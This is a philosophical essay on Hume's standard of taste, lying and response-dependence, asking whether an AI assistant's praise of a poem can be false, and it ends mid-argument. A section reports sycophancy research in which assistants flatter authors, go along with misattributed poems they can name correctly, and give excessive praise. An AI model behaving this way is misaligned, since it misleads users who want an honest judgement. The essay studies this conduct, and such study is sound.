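# Hume's standard of taste and whether an AI's praise can be false

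## What is being asked when we ask whether praise of a poem is true?

In his 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste", the Scottish philosopher David Hume tried to reconcile the idea that beauty is a matter of feeling with the seemingly conflicting idea that some people's verdicts on art are better than others'. Philosophers still disagree about whether he succeeded, and about whether a verdict on a poem can be true or false at all. The debate now matters in practice because people ask AI systems whether their poems, essays and designs are any good.

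A user shows a poem to an AI assistant and asks for an opinion. The assistant judges the poem to be ordinary, with tidy rhymes and a familiar subject, but replies that it is masterful.

Saying that the assistant lied combines several separate complaints. The reply may be false, because the poem is not masterful. It may be insincere, because it does not match the assistant's own assessment of the poem. Whether it is also a lie is a further question. For now, the assistant's "own assessment" can mean something modest, such as the rating the same system gives the poem when nothing indicates that a hopeful author is asking. Whether such a rating counts as a belief is a harder question.

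### Falsity, insincerity and lying

Whether the reply is false depends on the poem, but its sincerity depends only on how it compares with the assistant's assessment. Lying is closely related to insincerity, and philosophers have worked harder to define lying.

Philosophers disagree about whether lying requires an intention to deceive. On the traditional definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out, a person lies when she tells someone something she believes to be false, intending them to believe it. The philosopher Don Fallis's shorter definition, "you lie when you assert something that you believe to be false", omits that intention. *Lying and Deception*, an article on this dispute, includes the intention in the standard definition but notes that several philosophers now reject that requirement. Their favourite kind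 of example is a frightened witness who swears to a falsehood so that a gang will leave him alone, and who does not care whether anyone in court believes him. They think he is still lying.

The two definitions rarely lead to different conclusions about ordinary flattery, since a flatterer wants the poet to believe the compliment, but they might for an AI system's praise. A researcher can compare a model's praise with the rating the model gives the same poem elsewhere, but finding out what the model intends is much harder. Fallis's definition is therefore easier to apply to the assistant, though it still requires the assistant to have something like a belief.

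Neither definition requires the statement to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Gris is hiding. Ibbieta believes Gris is with his cousins but tells the guards he is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, and they arrest him. Ibbieta told the truth by accident, and on the traditional definition he lied. Similarly, if the poem really is masterful and the assistant has missed what is good about it, the reply is true but still just as much a lie.

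Some philosophers reject this result and hold, with the *Oxford English Dictionary*, that a lie must be false as well as believed false by the speaker. If they are right, nobody can lie by praising a poem unless such praise can be false.

A false statement can be sincere. An assistant with poor judgement might believe that any rhyming poem is masterful and tell its users so. It would make mistakes without lying. Its sincerity doesn't help a poet decide whether to send the work to a magazine, which is one reason to consider whether praise is false separately from whether it is honest.

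Insincerity is broader than lying. A person who exclaims "Wow!" over a poem that bored her has made no statement, so on the traditional definition she cannot have lied. She also doesn't lie if she truthfully says that she has never read anything quite like it, hoping the poet will take this as a compliment. Philosophers call this a palter, a truthful statement made in order to mislead. Some untruths are courtesies, like the servant's "Madam is not at home", which both parties may understand to mean that the visit is inconvenient. Perhaps some praise works like this too, but a user who has asked for an honest opinion is unlikely to hear "masterful" as politeness.

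Ordinary speakers do seem willing to call insincere praise a lie. Linguists gave people in Ecuador the example of a woman who asks her husband whether a new dress looks good on her. He says yes, although he thinks it is ugly and too tight. The linguists expected both Americans and Ecuadorians to call his answer a white lie, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes is still a lie on the traditional definition. Yet the husband's answer is largely a verdict of taste, and some philosophers hold that people cannot lie by making a statement they believe is neither true nor false. On that view, if verdicts of taste are neither true nor false, a speaker who knows this could praise any dress or poem without lying.

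### Can a verdict on a poem be true or false?

Philosophers call a statement truth-apt if it can be true or false. "The poem has fourteen lines" is truth-apt even if nobody has counted them, while the request "Read me another one" is not. "The poem is masterful" has the same grammatical form as the first example, but that alone does not show whether it is truth-apt.

In a weak sense, almost any sentence of praise can be true. Anyone who agrees that a wine is nice can also say "it is true that the wine is nice" without adding anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) contrasts this with a stronger sense, in which a judgement is true only if the opposite judgement is false. If one drinker finds the wine nice and another does not, neither has to be wrong. But many people think that when readers disagree about a poem, one of them must be wrong, at least in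 clear cases. The dispute over the assistant's reply is about truth in the stronger sense.

Truth-aptness is also separate from objectivity. In *The Judge-Dependence of Aesthetic and Moral Judgement*, Kölbel (2020) distinguishes whether judgements in an area can be true or false from whether their correctness is independent of the person judging. A judgement could be truth-apt and still depend on somebody's responses. This leaves room for three broad views of verdicts on art.

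On one view, a verdict reports or expresses the speaker's own feeling. If "this is masterful" reports that the speaker admires the poem, it is a claim about the speaker, and it is false exactly when the speaker doesn't admire the poem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* raises the difficulty that such a verdict gives the listener no information about the work's power to please anyone else. A user who asks an assistant about a poem would therefore learn about the assistant instead.

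If praise expresses a feeling without reporting it, the praise is neither true nor false. Robson and Sinclair (2022), in *Speculative Aesthetic Expressivism*, describe the crudest form of this idea, on which calling something beautiful is like grunting with pleasure. They find it implausible, partly because people come to doubt their verdicts when others disagree, but nobody can doubt a grunt. In Allan Gibbard's later, more careful version, to call a piece of music beautiful is to accept a norm that sanctions appreciating it. *Aesthetic Judgments, Evaluative Content, and (Hybrid) Expressivism* combines assertion with expression, so that a person who says "X is beautiful" both claims something and expresses an attitude.

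A second view holds that verdicts state facts about the work that do not depend on any observer. A poem would then have its merit much as a sonnet has its fourteen lines, and every reader alive could be wrong about it. This view easily explains why some verdicts are mistaken, but it requires a kind of fact that many philosophers find extravagant. Someone can reject it and still accept the weaker, common-sense claim that thinking a poem is good does not make it good.

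The third view is that verdicts state facts that depend on how suitable observers respond. Philosophers call this response-dependence, and King, in *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory*, explains it with colour. On such a theory, an apple is red because people see it as red under normal conditions. Someone who looks at it under a green lamp or has defective colour vision can still be wrong about its colour. King classes Hume's theory, which appeals to the joint verdict of qualified critics, as response-dependent.

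The second and third views can agree about every particular book. Most people apparently enjoy *The Da Vinci Code* more than *Middlemarch*, but a defender of either view can say that *Middlemarch* is better and that a fully informed reader would get more from it. The views disagree about which of these claims explains the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) presents the choice as a dilemma: either works have value because they please, or they please because they have value.

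The third view matters here because it makes the truth of praise independent of the assistant's feelings. It is far from clear that an AI system feels pleasure in a poem. If it feels none, all its praise is false on the view that praise reports the speaker's pleasure, and hollow on the view that praise expresses it, however good the poem is. On the third view, "masterful" is false if suitable readers would not respond to the poem in the way the word implies. An assistant that feels nothing could still get this right or wrong, just as a light meter can measure a lamp correctly or incorrectly without experiencing colour. The question also becomes partly empirical, since people can find readers and see how they respond. Hume's interpreters disagree about whether he thought verdicts could be true.

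### AI evaluators and the pull towards praise

An AI evaluator is an AI system asked to judge the quality of a piece of work. It can be a general chat assistant, as in the case above, or a system built for the purpose. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a purpose-built evaluator, a language model (a program that learns from a very large body of text to produce more of it) trained to comment on short fiction. Its developers say openly that it follows the consensus of the people who supplied the example judgements, and that this consensus may not suit every author's style or culture.

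General assistants' standards also come partly from people's ratings. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Crowd-workers read several responses to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the preference model, to predict how much people would like a response. They then adjust the assistant over many rounds of trial and scoring until the preference model scores its responses highly. Raters may check a compliment against the poem before rewarding it, but the procedure doesn't require this, so compliments will score well if raters like them.

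Sharma and colleagues use "sycophancy" to mean a model's seeking human approval in unwanted ways. In one test, they asked five assistants of the time to comment on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions, first with no hint of the user's opinion and then with a line such as "I wrote" or "I really like" the piece. The comments tended to become warmer when such a line was added, and became harsher when the user claimed to dislike the piece, though the text had not changed.

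Another of their tests bears on insincerity. The researchers chose 15 famous poems whose authors every assistant could name, credited each poem to the wrong poet, and asked for an analysis. The assistants often went along with the error. One discussed John Donne's "Song" as the work of Sylvia Plath, although it correctly named Donne when asked. Authorship is a matter of fact, so the mismatch between an assistant's analysis and its correct answer does not depend on any theory of taste.

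These models date from 2023, and later work complicates the explanation. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human choices between responses. People chose the more validating response more often, but the margin was 10.6 percentage points in one collection and only 1.5 in another, and ties were the most common result in all three. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. They also found that, across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

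Bhattacharjee and colleagues insist on the word "inappropriate". A model that agrees with a correct claim is not being sycophantic, and by the same reasoning neither is a model that praises a fine poem. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) apply this to praise by estimating how much a response contains and how much the occasion warrants, and counting only the excess. By their measure, 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash contained excessive praise. The rate varied widely by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 0.3% on chemistry questions and 41.9% on moral reasoning. When a user in the role of a teacher offered the sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", the same model said it had "a poetic, contemplative quality".

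Excessive praise in this sense is not quite the same as false praise. How much praise is warranted depends partly on who is asking, since a small child who adds five and five deserves warmth that would be absurd towards a professor of mathematics. The warranted amount also depends on the quality of the contribution, which Vennemeyer and colleagues could take from existing tests. Correct answers in arithmetic or chemistry scored one and wrong answers zero, and the moral arguments came with a scoring rubric. The user's poem has no answer key, so a researcher who wants to measure how far the assistant over-praised it must first decide whose judgement of the poem to count.

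## What did Hume say the standard of taste is?

Hume argued that the judgements that count are those of a group of unusually good critics, and much of his essay "Of the Standard of Taste" explains what makes a critic good. He wrote it in a hurry to lengthen a planned volume. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had withdrawn essays on suicide and the immortality of the soul, and his publisher told him that the remaining pages were too few to bind. Over the next twenty years he made nearly two hundred small corrections to the essay, mostly to the punctuation, but never changed the argument.

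Hume begins *Of the Standard of Taste* by observing that people disagree about art even more than they seem to (paragraphs 1 and 2). Everyone praises elegance in writing and condemns affectation, because the words themselves imply praise and blame. But when critics discuss a particular poem, they find that they meant different things by "elegance". Hume thinks the opposite usually happens in scientific disputes, where people who explain their terms often find they agreed all along. In paragraph 6 he says it is natural to look for a standard of taste, which he describes as a rule that would reconcile people's sentiments, or at least a decision in favour of one sentiment and against another.

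### Two pieces of common sense

Paragraph 7 gives the case against any such standard. An opinion refers to something beyond itself, so if a thousand people hold different opinions about the same matter of fact, only one of them can be right. A sentiment, Hume's word for a felt response of pleasure or displeasure, refers to nothing beyond itself and is real whenever someone feels it, so a thousand readers can have different sentiments about one poem and all be right. On this view, arguing about real beauty is as pointless as arguing about whether a food is really sweet or bitter. Common sense seems to agree, since a proverb says not to dispute about tastes.

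In paragraph 8, Hume points out that common sense also supports the opposite conclusion. He compares John Ogilby, a seventeenth-century translator of Virgil and Homer, with John Milton, the author of *Paradise Lost*. Anyone who claimed that the two were equal would sound as foolish as someone who claimed that a molehill was as high as Tenerife. Some people may prefer Ogilby, but nobody takes their preference seriously. Hume thinks people accept the equality of tastes only when the works are close in merit, and forget it when the gap is large.

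This observation describes how people behave but doesn't prove that they are right. In his other example, Hume thought it equally absurd to rank John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison, but few critics today would find a preference for Bunyan ridiculous. So Hume needs some way to tell a sound consensus from a local one.

Hume accepts part of the argument in paragraph 7. He repeats in paragraph 16 that beauty is not a quality in objects, and he had said much the same in earlier books. But he rejects the conclusion that each person should be content with his own sentiment and leave other people's alone.

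### Why the rules of art rest on experience

One could show that some verdicts are better than others by finding rules for good writing. In paragraph 9, Hume says such rules are general observations about "what has been universally found to please in all countries and in all ages", and denies that anyone can discover them by pure reasoning, the way a mathematician proves a theorem. For example, people know only from experience that a poem would be very dull if the poet removed every metaphor and exaggeration because it was literally untrue.

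Hume never gives a clear example of a rule in the essay. He had given one in an earlier book, where he said that painters and sculptors must balance their figures, because an unbalanced figure makes people think of falling and pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports three principles that the philosopher Timothy Costelloe drew from Hume's remarks on poetry. A poem should depict what is familiar or at least plausible, its ideas should cohere, and its style should be simple rather than heavily ornamented.

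The Italian poet Ludovico Ariosto broke rules of this kind. His stories are improbable and incoherent, he mixes the serious with the comic, and he keeps interrupting his own narrative. Readers enjoy him anyway. Hume explains that they enjoy his clear and forceful expression, his inventiveness and his natural pictures of the passions, and that these pleasures outweigh the faults. But he concedes that if readers' pleasure came from the interruptions and the improbable stories, they would not be faults, and critics would have to give up the rules against them. Kwok (2014), in *Reading Hume's 'Of the Standard of Taste'*, concludes that for Hume, sentiment is the ultimate evidence, and that critics should revise a rule when it conflicts with what people feel.

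A critic can still defend a rule by insisting that a work pleases in spite of breaking it. Checking this requires finding out which features cause the pleasure, and we can't tell from a feeling what caused it. Hume's best suggestion, in paragraph 16, is to observe a quality on its own and in a high degree before looking for it in a complicated work.

### Homer's fame as evidence

For Hume, one reader's reaction on one occasion is weak evidence about a poem. In paragraph 10, he compares the finer emotions to the small springs of a machine, which the slightest disturbance can upset. He calls testing a poem's effect an experiment, and says it will mislead unless the reader has a calm mind, a suitable time and place, and full attention. He thinks people can learn more from the admiration a work keeps over centuries, an idea later philosophers call the test of time.

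Hume's example in paragraph 11 is Homer, whose poems pleased Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier and still pleased Paris and London in Hume's day. Authority or prejudice may make a bad poet fashionable, but his reputation fades when he is read by foreigners and later generations who don't share the prejudice. Envy can hold back a good poet, but its influence weakens as his work spreads beyond the people who knew him. Homer's admirers had different governments, religions and languages, so Hume infers that their admiration came from something in the poems that suits human nature.

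Hume therefore claims in paragraph 12 that certain qualities naturally please people and others displease them. When a quality doesn't have its usual effect, he blames a defect in the person. A man with a fever doesn't trust his palate, and a man with jaundice shouldn't judge colours. Hume draws the same comparison with colour that King uses to explain response-dependence. An object's true colour is the one a healthy eye sees in daylight, and Hume has to say what corresponds to daylight and a healthy eye when someone judges a poem.

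Fame is an unreliable guide to merit in the meantime. Windsor points out in *Not Circular* (2023) that Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and was not "rediscovered" until the early twentieth. Someone who judged him by his reputation in 1800 would have underrated him. No one can apply the test of time to a poem a friend wrote last week, so a new poem needs a judge, or at least a rule that applies to it.

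### Sancho's kinsmen and the key

In paragraph 14, Hume says that many people fail to feel the proper sentiment because they lack delicacy, the ability to notice and respond to small or mixed qualities. Everyone claims to have it. To explain it, he borrows a story that Sancho Panza tells in Cervantes's *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho's kinsmen try wine from a large cask, and people expect the wine to be excellent. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather. The other also approves of it but tastes iron. People ridicule them both. When the cask is empty, there is an old key at the bottom with a leather thong tied to it.

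Hume changed Cervantes's story to suit his purpose. MacLachlan (1986), in *Hume and the Standard of Taste*, notes that in the original one kinsman only touches the wine with the tip of his tongue, the other only sniffs it, and nobody laughs at them. Shelley (1994), in *Hume's Double Standard of Taste*, notes that Cervantes's tasters report the flavours, whereas Hume's treat them as faults in the wine. Hume thus turned a tall tale about sensitive palates into a dispute about quality between the two kinsmen and a scornful crowd.

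The key stands for the general rules of art, which a critic can use to show other people that her taste is better than theirs. In paragraph 16 Hume compares finding the key to producing these rules. The key does not stand for a beauty or ugliness in the work that a good critic detects and others miss, because Hume has just repeated that beauty is not in the object. He says the object has only qualities "fitted by nature" to produce certain feelings.

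Windsor explains that Hume needs rules because the key proves only that the kinsmen really tasted leather and iron, not that leather and iron make a wine worse. With a poem, people often disagree about whether a quality makes it worse. A rule supplies the missing step by recording that a quality pleases or displeases people when they meet it in a strong and simple form.

Hume describes how a good critic could use a rule to silence a bad one. The good critic states an accepted principle of art and gives examples whose effect the bad critic admits to feeling. She then shows that the same principle applies to the disputed work, where he had felt nothing. Hume says the bad critic must conclude that the fault lies in himself. Windsor imagines two visitors to the National Gallery in London arguing about Caravaggio. One points out that a disciple's receding hand in *The Supper at Emmaus* is too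 large, and the other has to admit that he missed it. But Windsor thinks Hume's "must" is too strong. Unnatural proportions may be a blemish in an Italian baroque painting but not in a cubist one, so a rule gives a reason for a verdict without guaranteeing it.

MacLachlan finds the comparison with the key odd. The key proved the kinsmen right against the majority, but a rule of art rests on general agreement, so the good critic seems to win by siding with the majority. A reasonable reply is that people can agree about a quality when it is obvious and still miss it when it is faint. The drinkers who laughed at the kinsmen would presumably have disliked a wine that tasted strongly of iron. Kwok also points out that the bad critic can do more than defer to his opponent. If the examples make him more sensitive to the quality, he can return to the work and compare his new response with his old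 one.

Hume says that if nobody had emptied the cask, the kinsmen's taste would have been just as delicate and the other drinkers' just as dull, but it would have been harder to convince the bystanders. Similarly, he says, some people would still have judged writing better than others even if critics had never formulated rules or recognised models of excellence, though the bad critic would have been harder to silence. A reader who can't explain what is wrong with a poem may therefore be a better judge of it than one who argues well.

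### The five qualities of a true judge

Hume's true judge has delicacy, practice, wide comparison, freedom from prejudice and strong sense. Windsor agrees with an earlier scholar, Peter Jones, that practice and comparison are really procedures for improving taste. A person can therefore acquire much of what Hume asks for.

Hume would test a taster's delicacy with a mixture of small ingredients rather than strong flavours, to see whether the taster can still perceive each ingredient (paragraph 17). Almost anyone can hear that a poem rhymes, but sensing that a word is there only for the rhyme takes more delicacy. Critics who lack delicacy respond to the most obvious qualities and miss "the finer touches" (paragraph 23). On Windsor's reading, the critic must feel pleasure or displeasure at those touches as well as notice them, since there is no beauty without such feelings.

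People who are new to an art form have confused feelings about it. At most, they can say hesitantly that a work as a whole is beautiful or ugly. With practice, they learn to tell which parts are good, how good they are, and in what way (paragraph 18). Practice also includes going back to the same work several times, because a first reading brings a "flutter or hurry of thought" and because florid, superficial writing often pleases at first and then becomes tiresome (paragraph 19). The requirement of practice may have exceptions. Windsor mentions the art critic Clement Greenberg, who was famous for refusing to spend time with a painting before he reached a verdict.

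A critic learns how much praise a work deserves by comparing it with others. Even the coarsest painting has some bright colour and some likeness to its subject, and even a vulgar ballad has some harmony. Someone who has met nothing better may admire them intensely (paragraph 20). A critic who has made no comparisons therefore admires trivial beauties that deserve to count as defects. Calling a poem "masterful" places it among the best of its kind, so a reader who knows only a few poems may be right that this one has pleasing rhymes without knowing whether it is masterful. Windsor argues that critics must also compare bad works, or they won't know how much blame to give.

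Freedom from prejudice requires the critic to consider nothing but the work itself (paragraph 21). If she is the author's friend or enemy, she must set that aside when she judges a work meant for the public. Hume says she must think of herself as "a man in general" and forget, if possible, her own circumstances. If she doesn't, he says, prejudice has "perverted" her sentiments. A devoted friend may sincerely feel more pleasure in a poem than it deserves, so her praise can be honest and still be poor evidence of the poem's quality.

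Hume wants the critic to take up the point of view of the work's intended audience. An orator speaks to a particular audience, and a critic from another age or country has to put herself in that audience's place before she can judge the speech. Mason (2001), in *Moral Prejudice and Aesthetic Deformity*, therefore calls Hume's judge "less an impartial observer than a cultural chameleon". Mason gives the example of an old portrait of a couple in magnificent ruffs and hooped petticoats. The judge has to imagine sharing the original viewers' tastes until she takes pleasure in the portrait herself. Working out that they would have loved it, or being pleased on their behalf, isn't enough. Hume later sets a limit, refusing to enter into sentiments he finds immoral (paragraph 32).

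Strong sense, or good reasoning, helps a critic keep prejudice in check. She also needs it to hold all the parts of a complex work in mind, see how they fit together, and judge whether the work achieves its purpose (paragraph 22). That purpose is to persuade in oratory, to instruct in history, and to please through the passions and imagination in poetry. She must also judge whether the characters in a tragedy reason and act as people like them would. Critics who lack strong sense miss the beauties of design and reasoning, which Hume ranks highest. Here too Windsor suggests an exception, since some people may appreciate certain kinds of dance music best when they are drunk.

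Together, the five qualities play the role in judging art that daylight and a healthy eye play in judging colour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *18th Century British Aesthetics*, delicacy, practice and strong sense ensure that the critic perceives the relevant features of the work, while comparison and freedom from prejudice ensure that her feeling is in proportion to those features.

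### The joint verdict, and the puzzle of two standards

At the end of paragraph 23, Hume says that the standard of taste is the "joint verdict" of true judges, when they reach one. He also says that most people lack one or more of the five qualities, and that true judges are rare even in the most cultivated ages.

Hume now seems to have offered two standards, the rules of art and the verdict of true judges. He had left room for both in paragraph 6, where he defined the standard as a rule or "at least, a decision". The choice matters in practice to a poet who wants to know whether her poem is any good, because someone could in principle check the poem against a set of rules, but a joint verdict requires suitable people to read it and respond.

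The philosopher Jeffrey Wieand, whose view Shelley discusses, holds that the rules are the real standard and that true judges are only a practical guide to them, because judges can make mistakes. Sancho's kinsmen had remarkable palates, yet one of them missed the iron and the other missed the leather. Shelley concludes instead that neither kinsman showed delicacy on this occasion, since Hume defines it as letting nothing escape, and that a true judge in the full sense would never be wrong. On Shelley's reading, Hume still asks for a joint verdict because one judge's preference might reflect a blameless difference of temperament, age or culture. That explanation becomes less likely as more judges agree.

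Shelley thinks that Hume would have preferred rules, since a single rule can settle many disputes and persuade the losing side, while a judge's verdict settles only one dispute and may not persuade the loser. But Hume never formulated the rules and described the judges in detail, so he placed more confidence in the judges.

For Windsor, the joint verdict alone is the standard, and the rules are evidence of who has delicacy. Rules identify particular merits and faults, such as the oversized hand in the Caravaggio, but somebody still has to weigh these against everything else to judge how good the painting is as a whole. This reading fits the text best because it explains why Hume calls the joint verdict the "true standard", and why he says that some people would judge better than others even if nobody had ever written down a rule. But the dispute continues. *The Chief Business of the True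 Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) argues that the joint verdict is the standard because it includes the judges' blameless differences, not because their verdicts converge.

Shelley acknowledges a problem with his reading, since no real critic is always right. We therefore can't consult a flawless critic about a poem. Later philosophers call this figure an ideal critic, a phrase Hume doesn't use.

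### "Of fact, not of sentiment"

In paragraph 24, Hume asks where to find true judges and how to tell them from pretenders. He calls these questions "embarrassing" because they could bring back the uncertainty he was trying to escape, since people who can't agree about poems may not agree about critics either.

Hume replies in paragraph 25 that whether a particular critic has good sense, a delicate imagination and freedom from prejudice is a question "of fact, not of sentiment". People may disagree about the answer, but they can argue as they would about any other factual matter, by producing the best evidence they have. For example, they can ask whether the critic is the poet's sister, how many sonnets she has read, and whether she read the one she is judging more than once. Hume adds that everyone agrees such qualities are valuable in a critic. Delicacy is harder to check than family relationships,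 and many of Hume's readers have accused him of circular reasoning about it.

Hume also thinks good judges are easier to find in practice than in theory. They are rare, but their sound understanding makes them stand out in society, and they can point out fine passages that others would have missed but can enjoy once they see them (paragraph 27). He even thinks judgments of taste last longer than philosophical theories. Aristotle, Plato, Epicurus and Descartes may give way to one another, while Terence and Virgil keep their readers (paragraph 26).

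Hume claims to have proved something modest. He says it is enough for his purpose if people's tastes are not all equally good, and if everyone would acknowledge that some people are better judges than others, however hard it may be to pick them out. He says that whether a critic is qualified is a matter of fact, but he does not say in the same passage that her verdict on a poem is one too.

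## Does the standard make verdicts on art true or false?

Hume never says that praise of a dull poem is false, though this seems to follow if the joint verdict of true judges is the standard of taste. He calls the taste of people who prefer Ogilby to Milton "absurd and ridiculous", but a taste can be ridiculous without being false. His readers disagree about whether he thought verdicts could be false at all.

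### Did Hume think beauty was a power to please?

The philosophers Anthony Savile, Mary Mothersill and Jerrold Levinson read Hume as saying that beauty is a disposition, a tendency in an object to please suitable observers. Similarly, to call a piece of cork buoyant is roughly to say that it would float if someone put it in water, which can be true even if the cork never gets wet. If beauty works this way, a poem that has lain in a drawer since its author died may still be beautiful. A person who denies that it is beautiful says something false if suitable readers would take pleasure in it.

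Several passages support this reading. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume describes beauty as an "order and constitution of parts" fitted to please the soul, and his essay on taste says much the same about certain qualities in objects. The *Treatise* also compares virtue and vice with sounds, colours, heat and cold. Peter Kivy, another interpreter, thinks Hume understood beauty largely on the model of colour. If so, "the poem is beautiful" can be true in the same way as "the apple is red".

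Ted Gracyk, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Hume's aesthetics, rejects this reading. He thinks that for Hume, verdicts of sentiment have no truth value, so one critic can be worse than another without saying anything false. He cites a line from *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*: "Truth is disputable; not taste." That line is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hume is presenting one side's argument in a debate about morality. But near the end of the same book, he says in his own voice that reason gives people knowledge of truth and falsehood, while taste gives them the sentiment of beauty. Hume describes taste as "gilding or staining" objects with colours borrowed from our own feelings.

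Gracyk also argues that Hume rejects an implication of a dispositional theory. Someone who knows that one vase is brittle can infer that another vase of the same thin glass is too. But Hume denies that we can infer an object's beauty before we have any feeling about it. Knowing that a sonnet has the same form as a beautiful one gives us no reason to think it is equally fine. Hume also held that every idea copies an earlier impression, and that the idea of beauty comes from the feeling of approval. If beauty were a disposition, the idea of it would be a more complicated idea of causes and effects, and people would need to work out what causes the feeling before they could call anything beautiful. Hume says that they sometimes recognise beauty before any such reasoning.

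Another difficulty is that calling something beautiful recommends it, whereas calling ice cold doesn't recommend ice. Gracyk suggests that the dispositional passages may be slips in wording or, more probably, that Hume thought nobody could define words such as "beautiful" in other terms. On Gracyk's reading, a bad critic's verdict is like laughter at a funeral, in that we can explain what is wrong with it even though it isn't false.

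Beauty may be a disposition even though people recognise it before thinking about causes, just as they recognised water long before they knew its chemistry. And even if a sentiment has no truth value, a verdict may have one, because it is more than a sentiment. Gracyk himself points out that Hume draws this distinction. Hume says that when a man calls someone's behaviour vicious, he "speaks another language" from that of his private feelings and expects his whole audience to agree with him. This extra claim on other people's agreement might be true or false.

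Hume's direct statements about truth and taste still favour Gracyk. But both sides can accept that "true judges would jointly approve of this poem" is true or false. If a critic's qualifications are a matter of fact, as Hume says, then so is whether qualified critics would enjoy a particular poem. The two sides disagree about whether someone who calls the poem excellent is making that factual claim. Many later philosophers have held that the verdict and the claim are at least very closely connected.

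### What "if and only if" leaves open

On the usual modern version of Hume's theory, a work is good if and only if true judges would approve of it under suitable conditions. *Objective Aesthetic Values in Art* (McGorrigan, 2015) defends a variant that replaces the judges' joint verdict with the experience of a single critic in ideal circumstances. On this variant, a work is beautiful if and only if such a critic would experience it as beautiful, and the same holds for other merits and faults, such as elegance and ugliness. McGorrigan allows that one ideal critic may notice a merit that another misses.

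The formula means only that two things always go together, which can happen for different reasons. McGorrigan gives the example of chick-sexers, experts who can tell whether a newly hatched chick is male. If an expert is good enough, a chick is male if and only if she would say it is, but her saying so doesn't make it male. A cat is called Fox if and only if its owner calls it Fox, but here the owner's decision gives the cat its name. A philosopher who accepts the formula about art can say either that the judges' approval makes a poem good or that the judges detect a goodness the poem already has. McGorrigan considers denying both, but thinks this would leave it a mystery why the judges' approval always matched the poem's merit.

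McGorrigan prefers the view that judges detect merit rather than create it. A tape measure shows how long a table is without giving the table its length, and a clock can keep perfect time without making the time what it is. He finds some support for this view in Hume's story of the wine, where the kinsmen's remarks did not put the key in the cask. Hume's true judges also have qualities that help them see a work clearly. If their feelings created beauty, McGorrigan says, Hume might have asked for critics with wild imaginations instead. Shelley replies that judging a work has two stages. The critic first perceives its features and then has a feeling about them, and the story of the key might illustrate only the first stage.

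McGorrigan thinks that merit depends on what human beings are like. If people who look closely and without prejudice tend to find certain features of Van Gogh's paintings beautiful, he says, that tendency helps to make the features valuable, although no one's actual experience of the paintings does. He also holds that a work's capacity to produce experiences is valuable only because the experiences themselves are. A tape-measure is therefore an imperfect comparison, because a table would be just as long even if people had evolved to dislike long tables.

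Praise for a poem can be false whether true judges make poems good by approving of them or only detect what is good. In the first case, calling a poem excellent is false when true judges would not approve of it. In the second, it is false when the poem lacks the quality they would have detected.

### What critics would feel and what it is fitting to feel

The formula is about what true judges would approve of, which may differ from what deserves approval. King uses this distinction to divide response-dependent theories into two groups. According to a dispositional theory, a painting is beautiful if it tends to please people under conditions we can describe in purely factual terms. According to a fittingness theory, it is beautiful if it merits pleasure.

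King shows the difference by moving from colour to taste in food and then to art. The suitable conditions for judging whether something is "bitter" are fairly easy to describe. The taster needs a working tongue that isn't coated with toothpaste or grapefruit juice. "Delicious" is harder, because we may want a taster with discernment and good judgement, and to describe someone that way is already to evaluate them. King thinks that Hume's requirements, such as delicacy and good sense, are plausibly evaluative in the same way. If so, Hume's theory is about fitting responses. His remark that a critic's good sense is a matter "of fact" seems to count against this, but he adds that everyone values the qualities he lists, so the text allows both interpretations.

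A fittingness theory can explain how many normal people could be wrong about a work of art. It is much easier to believe that a large, healthy and attentive public has admired a bad painting than that most people with healthy eyes are wrong about which things are red.

King also imagines a work that its audience appreciates because it flatters them. Making the work more flattering would not make it better, but this is hard to explain on a dispositional theory, since the audience would enjoy the work more. A defender could stipulate that the critics must be immune to flattery. But people can enjoy a work for countless other irrelevant reasons, such as a good dinner beforehand, and the defender needs a principle for excluding them. The obvious principle is to exclude any pleasure unrelated to the work's quality, but this relies on the notion of quality that the theory was supposed to explain.

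The fittingness theory has its own problem, because it explains one evaluative idea with another. Much of the appeal of Hume's approach was that it relied on ordinary human pleasure and did not need any mysterious quality in the object. If someone asks what makes admiration for a poem fitting, a natural answer is that the poem is good, which makes the explanation circular. Defenders reply that the poem's more basic features, perhaps its rhythm and imagery, explain both why it is good and why admiration is fitting. King considers the circularity a powerful worry, but no worse for art than for ethics.

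King's more original objection applies to both kinds of theory. A novel such as Toni Morrison's *Beloved* may be good partly because it changes how its readers see the world. But the insight they gain is about the world, and response-dependent theories usually count only responses directed at the work. If they counted every effect, a pill that makes people see red when they swallow it would be a red pill. A fittingness theory also has to exclude bad reasons for a response, like admiring a tyrant because he will hurt you if you don't. Appreciating a novel for the insight you will gain looks similar, since in both cases the reason is what the response will do for you. King doesn't think this refutes response-dependence, but suggests that its defenders should settle for a restricted version.

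The difference matters if we try to check a verdict by experiment. If a dispositional theory is right, and we can describe the conditions, we could in principle show the poem to suitable readers and observe whether they enjoy it. If a fittingness theory is right, their enjoyment is still evidence, perhaps very good evidence, but they could all enjoy the poem and be mistaken about its merit.

### A chameleon, an angel and some yellow paint

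Michael Watkins and James Shelley instead attack response-dependence by describing good works that no critic could ever approve of. McGorrigan sets out their argument, which begins with a shy chameleon that is green in the dark but turns white as soon as there is enough light for anyone to see it. Suppose that a thing is green if and only if it would look green to a normal observer in normal conditions. Then the chameleon isn't green even in the dark, because such an observer would see a white animal. But it is green in the dark, so the formula seems to be wrong.

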